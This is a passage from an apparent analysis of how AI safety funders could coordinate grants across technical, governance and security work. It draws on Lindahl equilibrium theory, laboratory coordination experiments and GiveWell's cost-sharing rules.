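Suppose a technical funder has $80 million and values technical work and governance equally, while a security funder has $40 million and values governance and security equally. If each splits its budget evenly between the two routes it values, technical work gets $40 million, governance $60 million and security $20 million. The technical funder's utility is 40 and the security funder's is 20, and the last $20 million for governance adds to neither funder's utility.

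In equilibrium, each route gets $40 million. The technical funder's grants stay the same, and the security funder spends its whole budget on security. The security funder's utility doubles, and the technical funder is no worse off.

The security funder values governance as much as security but relies on the other funder to pay for it. Anyone who looked only at the grants would wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about governance. When grant records show funders specializing, the reason could therefore be either different values or a sensible response to one another.

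How much the funders specialize depends on their budgets. In the next table, the technical funder's budget stays at $80 million while the security funder's varies. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Security funder's budget | Technical work | Governance | Security | Who pays for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | Technical funder |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Technical funder |
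| 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Technical funder 20, security funder 40 |
| 200 | 80 | 100 | 100 | Security funder |

Each of these divisions is also a Lindahl equilibrium, with several public goods instead of one. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) describes this equilibrium as a virtual market in which every funder faces its own price for each route. A funder's price for a route is the share of the route's cost that the funder pays, and the prices for any funded route add up to 1.

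When the security funder has $100 million, the technical funder pays 1 for technical work, 1/3 for governance and 0 for security. Sixty units each of technical work and governance cost it 60 + 20 = $80 million, which is its whole budget, so it can't afford a higher minimum. The security funder pays 2/3 for governance and 1 for security, so 60 units of each cost it 40 + 60 = $100 million. At these different prices, both funders want 60 units of each route they value. Kroer and Peters add that no group of funders could make all its members better off by leaving a Lindahl equilibrium with its own money.

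The equilibrium is efficient by the funders' own weights, which may be wrong. If all three routes are in fact necessary, the level of safety in the first row of the table is only 20. Dividing the same $100 million evenly would raise it to about 33, but the technical funder won't pay for security because it puts no weight on security. If the weights differ because the funders disagree about which dangers are real, they may gain more from comparing their evidence than from coordinating their grants. If both came to value all three routes equally, the equilibrium would give each route about $33 million.

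A route that no funder values gets no money, however large the budgets are. If that route is necessary, overall safety is zero under the strict weakest-link rule, even though neither funder could raise its own utility by changing its grants.

### Reaching the equilibrium by revising grants

Donors can reach the equilibrium without a central organizer. Brandt and colleagues show that the totals converge to it if donors repeatedly make their best response to what the others currently give. With budgets of $80 million and $40 million, this takes one step from the even split, because the security funder only has to move $20 million from governance to security.

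The split takes longer to settle when the technical funder has $80 million and the security funder has $100 million. Dividing each budget evenly gives technical work $40 million, governance $90 million and security $50 million. The technical funder moves first and shifts $25 million from governance to technical work, which leaves each with $65 million. The security funder then shifts $7.5 million from governance to security, which leaves each with $57.5 million. On its next two turns, the technical funder evens out technical work and governance at $61.25 million each, then at about $60.3 million each. Technical work's distance from its equilibrium level of $60 million shrinks by three quarters in each round.

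With equal weights, the funders' moves can't lead back to an earlier allocation, because each funder evens out the routes on its list as far as its budget allows, and making two amounts more equal without changing their sum raises their product. Here, the product of the three totals starts at 180,000, rises to 211,250 after the first move and to about 214,900 after the second, and approaches its maximum of 216,000.

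The funders have to take turns. Suppose two funders each have $10 million, value routes A and B equally, and have put everything into A. If both react at once, both move everything to B, and next time both move back. If one reacts first, each route gets $10 million and neither funder wants to change anything. Funders who rely on last year's totals have the same problem. Each could guard against this by moving only part of its money, and in this example moving half would balance the routes immediately. Real funders can't take back money they have paid out, so they can only correct the balance with new grants, which may take years.

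A clearinghouse could avoid the waiting by collecting weights and budgets and computing the equilibrium. Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* that an algorithm can find the exact equilibrium in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the number of donors and charities. This settled a question that Brandt and colleagues had left open. An efficient algorithm would matter for a platform with thousands of donors. For a handful of foundations, the arithmetic is easy, and agreeing on the weights is probably harder.

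### Partial complements

The equilibrium division doesn't depend on the strict weakest-link rule. Becker and colleagues restate a result from Brandt and colleagues that the equilibria are the same if each donor values every charity on their list equally and has a utility that is a sum over those charities, with the same diminishing returns in each. Two funders who saw no complementarity between their routes, only diminishing returns, would also settle on $40 million each. A balanced set of grants is therefore not evidence that funders believe the routes are complements.

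The equilibrium's good properties are more fragile. The next table gives the utilities of the technical funder and the security funder, in that order, for four ways of dividing the same $120 million. Each funder judges the two routes it values by their minimum, their product or their sum.

| Technical / governance / security ($ million) | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 / 20 (each splits evenly) | 40 and 20 | 2,400 and 1,200 | 100 and 80 |
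| 40 / 40 / 40 (equilibrium) | 40 and 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 | 80 and 80 |
| 30 / 60 / 30 | 30 and 30 | 1,800 and 1,800 | 90 and 90 |
| 0 / 120 / 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 120 and 120 |

Under the product rule, the milder form of complementarity, $40 million for each route is still an equilibrium, but both funders would prefer $60 million for governance and $30 million for each of the other two routes. Governance is the route they share, so money for it benefits both, but each funder counts only its own benefit. This doesn't matter under the weakest-link rule, because extra governance money would help neither funder. The product rule also changes who gains from coordinating. Moving from the even split to the equilibrium helps the security funder but lowers the technical funder's utility by a third.

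Brandt and colleagues point out that with such preferences the same rule is not only inefficient but can also be manipulated. Suppose an organizer computes the equilibrium from reported weights, and the technical funder falsely claims that technical work should get twice as much money as governance. Technical work then gets $60 million, and governance and security get $30 million each. The technical funder's product rises from 1,600 to 1,800, because the lie makes the security funder cover $10 million of governance, while the security funder's product falls from 1,600 to 900. If the technical funder cared about the minimum instead, the same lie would have lowered its utility from 40 to 30.

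### Substitutes and the Nash product rule

In the last column of the table, the routes are substitutes, so a funder cares only about the total spent on the routes it values. Both funders then do best if everything goes to governance, but best responses won't necessarily lead to that outcome. Each funder is indifferent between its two routes, so the even split is already an equilibrium.

Brandl and colleagues propose the *Nash product rule* for this case. Donors report their budgets and how much they value a dollar spent on each project, and the rule selects the division with the highest Nash welfare. With weakest-link preferences, that would be the equilibrium division. With substitutes, the rule gives all $120 million to governance.

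The rule is Pareto efficient and spends each donor's money only on projects that the donor finds acceptable. It also rewards participation. Brandl and colleagues prove that each extra dollar a donor contributes raises total spending on projects acceptable to that donor by at least a dollar. Two simpler alternatives are to split each donor's money evenly among their acceptable projects, which is inefficient, and to maximize the sum of utilities, which is efficient but can send a donor's whole contribution to a popular project that the donor doesn't value.

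A simple procedure leads to the same result. In each round, all donors redivide their budgets in proportion to the value they currently get from each project. Starting from the even split, the technical funder sees $40 million in technical work and $60 million in governance, so it divides its $80 million into $32 million for technical work and $48 million for governance. The security funder divides its $40 million into $30 million for governance and $10 million for security. This raises governance funding from $60 million to $78 million, and its share keeps growing in later rounds. All donors can move at once under this procedure, but they have to follow it even though no single step is in their own interest.

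Unlike the equilibrium rule for weakest-link preferences, the Nash product rule can reward lying. Suppose the technical funder still has $80 million but thinks a dollar for governance does half as much good as a dollar for technical work. Another funder has $40 million and values only governance. If both are honest, the rule gives technical work $40 million and governance $80 million, so the technical funder's utility is 40 + 40 = 80. If the technical funder claims that governance is worthless, the rule gives technical work $80 million and governance $40 million. Its true utility rises to 80 + 20 = 100, and the other funder's falls from 80 to 40. The lie works because a product is very sensitive to its smallest factors, so the rule gives a donor who seems to value few things more of those things.

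Better design can't remove this problem entirely. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Hylland implying that, when projects are substitutes, every efficient rule is open to such lies unless it follows one donor's wishes. Kroer and Peters note that even when donors only approve or reject projects, no rule can prevent lying, be efficient, and protect groups of donors from doing worse than they could with their own money.

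*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves that under the Nash product rule, a voter can at most double their utility by misreporting. This limit is somewhat reassuring when there are many voters who know little about one another. But a foundation with a large budget and a good idea of its peers' plans could still find it worthwhile to misreport for a smaller gain.

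Efficiency and honest reporting are therefore compatible under the strict weakest-link rule but conflict when the routes are substitutes. Rival technical methods are probably closer to substitutes than whole routes are, so an organizer might do better to ask funders how much each broad route should get than to ask them to score every project in one list.

### Where the assumptions may fail

All these rules assume that donors have already set the money aside. If funders can spend it elsewhere, free-riding returns. When the technical funder has $80 million and the security funder has $100 million, each route gets $60 million. If the technical funder adds $3 million, each route gains $1 million, because the security funder responds by moving $1 million from governance to security. In effect, a third of the new money goes to a route that the technical funder doesn't value. A technical funder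 with a good use for the money outside AI safety might reasonably keep it for that.

The models also assume that a route can absorb any amount of money. Kroer and Peters study projects with a limit on how much they can use, which is the same as a funding gap. In one of their examples, three funders have $2 million each. The first two both value a project that can use only $3 million, and each also values a separate project of its own. The third funder values only a project that nobody else does. Maximizing Nash welfare within the limit gives $3 million to the shared project and $3 million to the third funder's project. The first two funders have then paid $4 million and get only $3 million of work they value. With their own money, they could have filled the shared project's gap and put $0.5 million into each of their separate projects.

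Kroer and Peters solve this by computing a Lindahl equilibrium that respects the limits. In this example, their method gives the third funder's project only that funder's own $2 million. But limits can also allow several Lindahl equilibria. In another of their examples, two funders have $1 million each, and both like a project that can use exactly $1 million. Each also has a project that only it values. The shared project gets its $1 million in every equilibrium, but the funders can split that cost in any way, and each would rather the other paid. Their method selects an equal split, which seems fair.

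Limits can cause a different problem under the weakest-link rule. In the 80/40 case, suppose security can use only $30 million because there are too few qualified people. The security funder's utility then can't rise above 30, whatever it does with its last $10 million. If it gave that money to governance, the technical funder could raise both of its own routes from 40 to 45. The security funder's utility is the same either way, so the model doesn't predict whether it will give the money.

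Other projects are useless below a certain size. Becker and colleagues describe a game by Haret and others in which all projects cost the same and have value only if fully funded. The game always has an equilibrium, but it can be a poor one. Suppose every project costs $30 million and two funders have $15 million each. If each has put its money into a project that only it values, neither project goes ahead. Neither funder can fix this alone, even if both value a third project that they could pay for together.

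If funders disagree about returns to scale, there may be no equilibrium. In an example from Becker and colleagues, two funders with equal budgets value the same two routes. One believes in diminishing returns and wants the routes funded equally. The other believes in increasing returns, as if a field needed a critical mass, and wants one route to be as large as possible. The second funder moves money whenever the totals are equal, and the first then moves money to make them equal again.

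Finally, setting the weights requires knowing how much progress a dollar buys on each route, and nobody knows this. In the case with budgets of $80 million and $100 million, suppose a unit of security progress costs twice as much as a unit of governance progress. With the right weights, the equilibrium would be $45 million for technical work, $45 million for governance and $90 million for security, and the security funder's utility would be 45. If that funder wrongly assumes equal costs, each route gets $60 million. Security then makes only 30 units of progress, and the funder's utility is a third lower than with the right weights.

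The same mistake is harmless when the security funder has only $40 million, because it spends all of its money on security with either set of weights. A funder can act on a rough estimate of a route's costs when that route is clearly behind, but needs a better estimate when balancing several routes at similar levels.

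## Experiments and field studies of how donors respond to each other

The weakest-link models leave open which of many possible levels a group will reach, so economists have run laboratory games to find out. They have also tested what happens when donors must choose among several projects. In the project experiments described below, most players were undergraduates who earned between €14 and €20 for a session. AI safety funders handle far larger sums, often on someone else's behalf, and can talk to one another freely. The laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often funders will succeed. Differences between versions of a game are more useful because they suggest what makes coordination easier or harder.

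### Minimum-effort games

The *minimum-effort game* is a laboratory version of the weakest-link model. Each player privately picks a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest number in the group. In the version used by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, a player earned, in dollars,

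0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only $0.10. As with the dykes, everyone picking the same number is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the number, and the only obstacle to 7 is doubt about what the others will do.

That doubt was enough to ruin the outcome. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, reports that choices in groups of 14 to 16 people fell quickly to the lowest level and stayed there. Other researchers later got the same result with groups of 6 to 14. In some sessions, van Huyck and colleagues temporarily removed the cost of picking a high number, and players soon converged on the best outcome. When the cost returned, choices collapsed again. Funders who have cooperated on inexpensive tasks,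 such as sharing notes on applicants, may likewise have learned little about what each will do when cooperation costs millions.

Large groups have such trouble because each additional member makes it less likely that everyone will choose a high enough number. Raising one's number by one costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else has gone at least as high, so it pays only if the chance of that is above 50 percent. With a single partner, that partner must be more than 50 percent likely to go that high. With three others who decide independently, each must be about 79 percent likely, and with fifteen others, more than 95 percent.

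Van Huyck and colleagues also tested pairs and found that two people who stayed together for the whole game reached the best outcome, but people who met a new partner each round did not. This is encouraging for AI safety funders, who are few and deal with the same people year after year. But the game leaves out the temptation to free-ride, which funders still face because any of them can pay for any route.

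Coordination also gets easier when the weakest link matters less. In a later experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe, van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin tested groups of five and seven players whose earnings depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest choice. This difference affected players' first choices more than group size did. If AI safety work can succeed even when one route lags, funders may find it easier to settle on a high level of giving than the original experiment suggests.

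The same experiment let players choose among 101 levels of effort instead of seven, and in some versions effort rose gradually. This may mean people will raise their commitments if they can do so in small, cheap steps. But the games also ran for twice as many rounds, so it isn't clear which change helped.

### Talking, and building trust

The players in the original experiment could not discuss their choices. To test how much communication matters, other economists have used the *stag hunt*, a game in which two players each choose between a risky and a safe option. In one version, both get 1,000 points if both take the risk, a player who takes the risk alone gets nothing, and the safe option always gives 800. Devetag and Ortmann report that pairs often missed the better outcome when they could not communicate. They still missed it fairly often when only one player could send a message, but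 no longer did when both could.

Similar results hold in the minimum-effort game. Blume and Ortmann let players send free messages saying which number they intended to pick, and groups converged quickly on the best outcome. Two other teams charged people to play, one through an auction and the other at a fixed price, and this also completely solved the coordination problem. One explanation is that people who paid to play avoid choices that guarantee them a loss, and expect the other players to do the same.

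Communication helps less if a player can gain by misleading the other. Suppose the safe option earns 900 points when the partner takes the risk and 700 when the partner also plays safe. Someone who plans to play safe gains by encouraging the other to take the risk, so a promise to take it is weak evidence that they will. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured in 1990 that communication would help less in such cases, and Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments that support this.

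AI safety funders' situation is closer to this second game. A foundation that hopes to free-ride has some reason to overstate how much it plans to give. The results for free messages may therefore be too optimistic for funders, at least where nobody can check what they later do. Duffy and Feltovich found that coordination improved further when players risked being caught in a lie. Published grant records could be a similar check, but they often come out too late to affect the other funder's decision.

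Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that groups that start out large never coordinate efficiently in these experiments, but that efficient large groups can be grown from small ones. Weber started with small groups and added people who knew how the earlier rounds had gone. This only partly succeeded, because coordination in many of the groups eventually broke down. Still, the result suggests that a few funders should establish a record of keeping their promises before they invite others to join, and should show newcomers that record.

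People also do better when they can choose their partners. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave or merge groups in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups formed in most of their communities. In experiments by Riedl and coauthors, players who could choose whom to interact with reached the best outcome regardless of group size. Total welfare was 40 to 60 percent higher than without that choice. In early rounds, players who made high choices excluded those who made low ones, and the excluded players then raised their choices.

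Funders can exclude a free-rider from a joint grant round or stop sharing their research with it, but it still benefits from a safer world, so the penalty is weaker than in laboratory experiments. The penalty might still matter to a foundation that values its peers' advice and good opinion.

Starmer and coauthors measured how close group members felt to one another, using a scale adapted from psychology. Cohesive groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes in weakest-link games, and the evidence includes a pre-registered replication. An exploratory analysis suggests that members of these groups expected more of one another, rather than caring more about one another's earnings. If the same is true of funders, being able to predict a colleague's grants would help them more than goodwill. But the main result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that socializing would make a group of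 funders coordinate better.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that the conditions that help people coordinate, such as communication and repeated contact, also make an experiment more realistic. This is reasonable, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely checked how well these games match real situations. Players in the laboratory know exactly what each combination of choices will pay, and after each round they can work out how the group did. AI safety funders don't know how much one lagging route would matter, and they may never find out which route was furthest behind. Even with perfect communication, they could aim at the wrong level for each route.

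### Several projects and too few donors

Minimum-effort games have only one common goal, but donors usually have to decide where to give as well as how much. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) studied both decisions in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*. In their experiment, 240 people played 12 rounds in groups of four. Each round, every player received 55 tokens and independently divided them between a private account and one or more projects.

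Each token in the private account earned its owner two points. Tokens given to a project were lost unless the project received at least 132, which was 60 percent of the group's total. If it reached that threshold, every member earned one point for each token in the project, plus a bonus that was usually 30 points. Each player earned 110 points if nobody gave anything, and 206 if all four players gave 33 tokens each to the same project.

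Some groups had one project to fund and others had four, of which they could afford only one.

| Projects available | Rounds in which a project succeeded | Average gift (tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 37 | 189 |
| Four, one better than the rest | 81% | 36 | 188 |
| Four identical, one highlighted at random | 63% | 30 | 166 |
| Four identical | 48% | 28 | 143 |
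| Four, one worse than the rest | 38% | 27 | 130 |

Going from one project to four identical ones reduced both the amount people gave and the chance that anything got funded. In the first round, three quarters of the groups with one project funded it, but none of the groups with four funded any. The groups with four did better as players learned where the others were giving, and about 60 percent of them succeeded in the middle rounds. Part of the drop therefore came from the early rounds, before players had learned this.

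When one project was clearly better, the extra options did no harm. Highlighting a project at random seemed to help somewhat, but over the whole game the success rate did not differ significantly from the rate with one project or with four identical ones.

The last row is the most surprising. Its odd project was as good as the single project in the first row, and the three others paid a slightly higher bonus of 40 points. A group could have settled on the odd project immediately, because it was the only one that stood out. Instead, players pursued the better three and mostly failed to agree on one. They earned 59 points less per round than players who were never offered the better options. Funders who are each looking for the best organization in a crowded area might do better to agree on a good one.

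Unlike these players, AI safety funders can ask one another where they plan to give, so choosing between similar projects should cause them fewer problems. They can also make a grant conditional on others giving, or ask an organization to return money it can't use. Corazzini and colleagues expect donors would keep trying longer if they could get some of their money back, although they think the main effects would remain.

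The harm also depends on projects having a threshold. The same paper describes an experiment by Bernasconi and others in which splitting one public good into two identical parts, with no minimum for either, increased giving. A new research group that needs enough money to hire its first staff has something like a threshold, but an established organization that could use another $100,000 may not. A longer list of grantees is less of a concern when there is no threshold.

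In a further version, each player had 220 tokens, so the group could fund all four projects. Reaching all four thresholds required 60 percent of the group's tokens, the same share as with one project in the original game. Players gave 44 percent of their tokens, compared with 68 percent when there was only one project. At least one project succeeded in 77 percent of rounds, but all four did in only 24 percent, and that figure barely changed as the game went on.

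If every route in AI safety is necessary, the 24 percent is the more relevant number. But players earned money from each project separately, so they had no special reason to complete the set. If three finished projects had been worthless without the fourth, players might have tried harder to finish it or given up sooner. The experiment didn't test that case.

### Donations outside the laboratory

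Field studies offer some evidence on whether one appeal takes money from another. In a study of Catholic Masses discussed by Corazzini and colleagues, Cairns and Slonim found that people gave significantly less to the first collection when they knew a second was coming. The two collections typically went to different causes. Shang and Croson, by contrast, found that the total raised in one public radio drive did not affect later giving.

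Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that rewards for giving blood increased donations but also led some donors to switch locations. An organizer who counted only the donations at the rewarded location would have overestimated the benefit. The same mistake is possible with a match or a lead gift for one AI safety route, because some of the money it attracts may come from other routes. A foundation with a fixed safety budget can give more to one route only by giving less to the rest.

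Small donors also seem less sensitive to the number of options. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd let people either keep one euro or give it to a charity from a list, and the length of the list made no significant difference. Corazzini and colleagues think this is because one euro can't decide whether a large charity survives. A major funder's grant can decide whether a small AI safety organization survives. In this respect, a foundation may be more like the student with 55 tokens than the real donor with one euro.

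Failure rates on crowdfunding sites are harder to interpret. In August 2013, about 56 percent of projects on Kickstarter and 33 percent on Indiegogo failed to get funded. On Kiva, a site for small loans, the rate was about 8 percent in the year to May 2014. The sites list different kinds of projects, and some probably deserved to fail, so the figures can't be used to work out how many good projects missed out because donors were spread across too many projects.

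### Giving through an intermediary

Donors can avoid spreading money too thinly by letting somebody else decide where it goes. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019) added this option to the game in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*. Their groups of four chose among twelve projects, four of which paid a higher bonus than the rest. The computer changed which four projects paid the higher bonus every four rounds.

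In some groups, the computer also chose one member each round as an intermediary, and the other three could transfer tokens to that person before anyone gave to a project. In one version the intermediary could keep the tokens, while in the other they had to pass them on to projects but could choose which ones. Each version had 18 groups.

| Version | Rounds in which a project succeeded | Average gift (tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
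|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 39% | 24 | 133 |
| Intermediary free to keep the money | 30% | 17 | 128 |
| Intermediary bound to pass it on | 66% | 30 | 162 |

The bound intermediaries clearly raised the success rate but did not significantly raise total giving compared with having no intermediary, so the improvement came mainly from sending the money to the same place. A bound intermediary therefore helps more with the allocation problem than with the contribution problem. People gave less when intermediaries were free to keep the money than when there was no intermediary, although the evidence for that drop is weaker after correcting for multiple comparisons.

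The benefit was largest when the best projects had just changed. In those rounds, groups without an intermediary succeeded 0, 0 and 6 percent of the time, compared with 50, 67 and 67 percent for groups with a bound intermediary. This could matter in AI safety, where a new kind of model or a new law can quickly change which projects are most urgent, and where separate funders may each need months to notice which others have changed what they fund.

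The rule also affected how much people gave. Out of the 165 tokens they had between them, the three other members transferred an average of 85 to a bound intermediary but only 48 to a free one. Bound intermediaries then added about 25 tokens of their own, while free ones added almost nothing overall.

Corazzini and colleagues have in mind a broader risk than a fund pocketing its donors' money, which a professional fund is unlikely to do. The risk includes spending on extra staff or on projects the donors didn't intend to support. An AI safety donor might worry that a pooled fund will put most of its money into a route the donor considers unimportant. Fixing each route's share would reassure that donor, but would also make it harder for the fund to respond when priorities change. The players in the experiment did not face this trade-off, because they all agreed on which four projects were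 best.

### When one donor is much richer

In the experiments described so far, all donors had the same amount to give. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, instead gave the four members of some groups 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens. Each member also had a different favorite among four good projects, and the group could fund only one.

Groups whose members had different favorites and unequal budgets succeeded in 57 percent of rounds. When they succeeded, they funded the richest member's favorite about 96 percent of the time, because it was an obvious choice for everyone to coordinate on. When budgets were equal, the success rate was only 34 percent.

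In the first round, before anyone had seen what the others gave, the three poorer members together put an average of 42 tokens into the richest member's favorite project and 23 into the next most popular one. They were guessing where the money would go, so the richest member did not have to attract them with a large first gift. Across the whole experiment, 49 of the 60 groups funded the same project every time they succeeded, and only two ever switched.

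Following the richest donor made sense in this game because a second project would have wasted money. The same choice would be a mistake for smaller AI safety funders if the routes are complements and Coefficient Giving has already filled the gap on its preferred route. Professional funders may well see this, but the experiment shows that people readily use the largest donor as a guide, even without evidence that its preferred project is better.

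*Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) examines whether a large donor should give first. Each group had one player with 76 tokens and three with 48 each. The large donor gave before, at the same time as, or after the others. In some groups, the smaller donors shared one favorite project, and in others they had three equally good favorites. The table gives the share of rounds in which a project succeeded.

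| Smaller donors' preferences | Large donor first | All at once | Large donor last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible favorites | 76% | 48% | 63% |
| One shared favorite | 71% | 59% | 79% |

The large donor helped most by going first when the smaller donors had no obvious project to agree on. When the smaller donors already shared a favorite, going last looked best, because the large donor could see how much was missing and supply it. The first effect is statistically clear, but the second is borderline. With only 15 groups in each version, the difference between going first and going last in the bottom row is too small to base a policy on.

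Going first gave the large donor a lot of influence. In groups where the smaller donors had three possible favorites, the large donor's own favorite succeeded in 60 percent of rounds and the others' favorites in 16 percent. When the smaller donors shared a favorite, that project won more often, whatever the timing. A large AI safety funder that announces its plans early may therefore help coordinate funders who have different priorities, but it will also lead them to repeat any mistake it has made about which work is most needed. Smaller funders have more influence if they agree among themselves first.

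Corazzini and colleagues suggest that seed money suits donors who are split among projects, while matching funds suit those who already agree on a project but fear it will fall short. This is an inference from the timing of gifts in the game, which did not include a matching offer.

Free-riding was limited whether the large donor went first or last, although theory suggests that either order could encourage it. A large donor who goes first could give very little and leave the rest to the others, as in Varian's model, and one who goes last could end up paying for everything the others held back. In groups with a shared favorite, the smaller donors did rely somewhat on a large donor who went last. They gave about 30 tokens each to successful projects, compared with 38 when everyone moved at once, while the large donor gave 48 instead of 43. But more projects succeeded, and both the large donor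 and the smaller ones earned more on average.

This restraint may depend on the donors needing each other. They played together for 12 rounds, so anyone who gave too little could expect the others to respond. The large donor also had only 76 tokens, and a project needed 132, so it could not reach the threshold even with one partner. Coefficient Giving can pay for many AI safety projects alone, so smaller funders may feel less need to contribute than the students did.

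## Rules funders have used to share a funding gap

Foundations can publish a rule for sharing costs in advance, which the students in these experiments could not do. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy published much of their thinking about such rules between 2014 and 2016, while advising Good Ventures on how much of a charity's funding gap to fill if many smaller donors might fill it too.

Much of the reasoning carries over to AI safety, even though the charities distributed mosquito nets, deworming pills and cash in poor countries. Good Ventures is the main source of money in both cases, and donors can be tempted to leave a gap to someone richer whatever the charity does. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, about 70 percent of the total for the funders it lists, so smaller donors have good reason to wonder whether their gifts change anything.

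The comparison is weaker in other respects. A mosquito net protects a child whether or not anyone pays for deworming, but a half-funded route in AI safety may hold back all the others. The larger AI safety funders are also few enough to negotiate directly. The source of the money matters more in policy work, too. Coefficient Giving notes that a group working on European policy benefits from having European funders. Such a group would be better off if a European donor gave it $1 million, even if Coefficient Giving cut its own grant by the same amount.

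### The giver's dilemma

In 2014, GiveWell explained the giver's dilemma with two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they do best to give to another charity, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that both be honest and each pay half.

A reader, Michelle Hutchinson, suggested that one of the two funders fill the gap and that they decide together where the other's money goes. If they can't agree on a second charity, they can divide that money between their two favorites, so every charity gets what it would have received if they had split the gap. If they can agree, they may find something better than either would have chosen alone. This seems a better starting point for funders of complementary routes, because they need to agree on what to fund next as well as who pays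 for the first gap.

Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined, so by deciding last it could have brought each charity to the exact total that GiveWell wanted. But then an individual's gift to one charity would only have moved Good Ventures' money to another. To avoid this, Good Ventures announced its grants before December, when individuals do most of their giving. For similar reasons, GiveWell avoided frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum. That policy would be riskier for complementary routes, because donors need running totals to see which route is behind.

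A harder case arose when a donor privately told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift fully into account, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would have received $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor accepted this as fair. In effect, half of the gift was extra money for SCI and half replaced money from other donors.

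A few weeks later, GiveWell applied the same compromise to money donors had given it to pass on to charities. Anyone who thought a charity could use more than GiveWell's maximum could say so by email, and GiveWell would raise that maximum by half their gift. It acknowledged that some donors might instead give late or not report their gifts.

Another reader, David Barry, considered averaging the two sides' preferred totals, weighted by how much money each controlled. This method rewards donors for exaggerating the total they want. Barry calculated that a donor with $1 million who wanted SCI to have $25 million would raise the target by $4.35 million. Under GiveWell's rule, the increase depends on the size of the gift, so a donor gains nothing by naming a higher total. But a donor who secretly agrees with GiveWell's maximum can still gain by claiming to disagree.

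### Funging, matching and splitting

By late 2015, GiveWell's top charities had funding gaps of about $228 million, and Good Ventures was open to giving anything from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares matching with two other ways to respond to other donors:

- *Funging* means cutting one's own grant because another donor gave, so that the other donor's money in effect goes elsewhere.
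- *Splitting* means committing in advance to a fixed part of the gap, whatever others do.

Suppose a charity has a $10 million gap, and small donors increase their gifts from $3 million to $4 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Large funder's rule | Large funder's grant | Charity's total | Effect of the extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging (fill what is left) | 7, then 6 | 10, then 10 | 0 |
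| Matching, one to one | 3, then 4 | 6, then 8 | 2 |
| Splitting, 50 percent | 5, then 5 | 8, then 9 | 1 |

Funging fills the whole gap, and at first the large funder pays no more than necessary. But small donors lose their reason to give, and if they all stop giving, the large funder has to pay the full $10 million. GiveWell thought most individuals would not notice that their gifts made no difference to the charity, but it did not want to attract donors who misunderstood the effect of their gifts.

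Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, added in a comment that many donors were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' other grants. With funging, someone who gave money for mosquito nets would in effect be paying for those grants. AI safety donors could face the same problem if, for example, their gifts to alignment research freed a large funder's money for a policy campaign they opposed.

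Matching gives small donors the strongest incentive to contribute, but it makes the large funder's grants depend on those donors' choices. GiveWell worried that this could lead Good Ventures to give far too little or far too much, or to fund the wrong charities.

Splitting leaves small donors' incentive to give unchanged, because an extra $1 million from them adds exactly $1 million to the total. But part of the gap may stay unfilled. Splitting also works only if the large funder doesn't base its share on what it expects others to give. Otherwise, small donors could get the large funder to give more by giving less themselves, which would be funging again. GiveWell favored splitting because it could not negotiate with a large number of individuals. It wrote that major donors who could talk to each other could often agree on a fair division.

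### The 2015 formula and its replacement

GiveWell chose a form of splitting that made an exception for the most valuable gaps, and recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of two amounts:

grant = max(X, Y/2)

X is the total of the "must-fund" gaps, and Y is the total of a wider set that includes them. The must-fund gaps came to $24.9 million. They consisted of funding that was especially important for a charity's development, such as the cost of entering a new country, and funding to guarantee every top charity at least $1 million. The wider set consisted of gaps that suited individual donors and where funding would clearly do more good than giving cash to very poor people. It came to $88.8 million, so the formula gave about $44.4 million. GiveWell said it chose 50 percent largely to avoid basing the figure, or seeming to base it, on a forecast of individual giving.

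The formula set only the total. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) divides each charity's funding gap into parts and ranks them, because a charity's first million dollars can do much more good than its twentieth. Good Ventures was to fill the highest-ranked parts first, which would have it cover 57 percent of the gap at Deworm the World but only 4 percent at SCI.

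This left an important gap of $27.5 million at the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets. The foundation needed that much for a better-than-even chance that a lack of money wouldn't slow its work. GiveWell expected all other donors to give it only about $15 million by the end of January.

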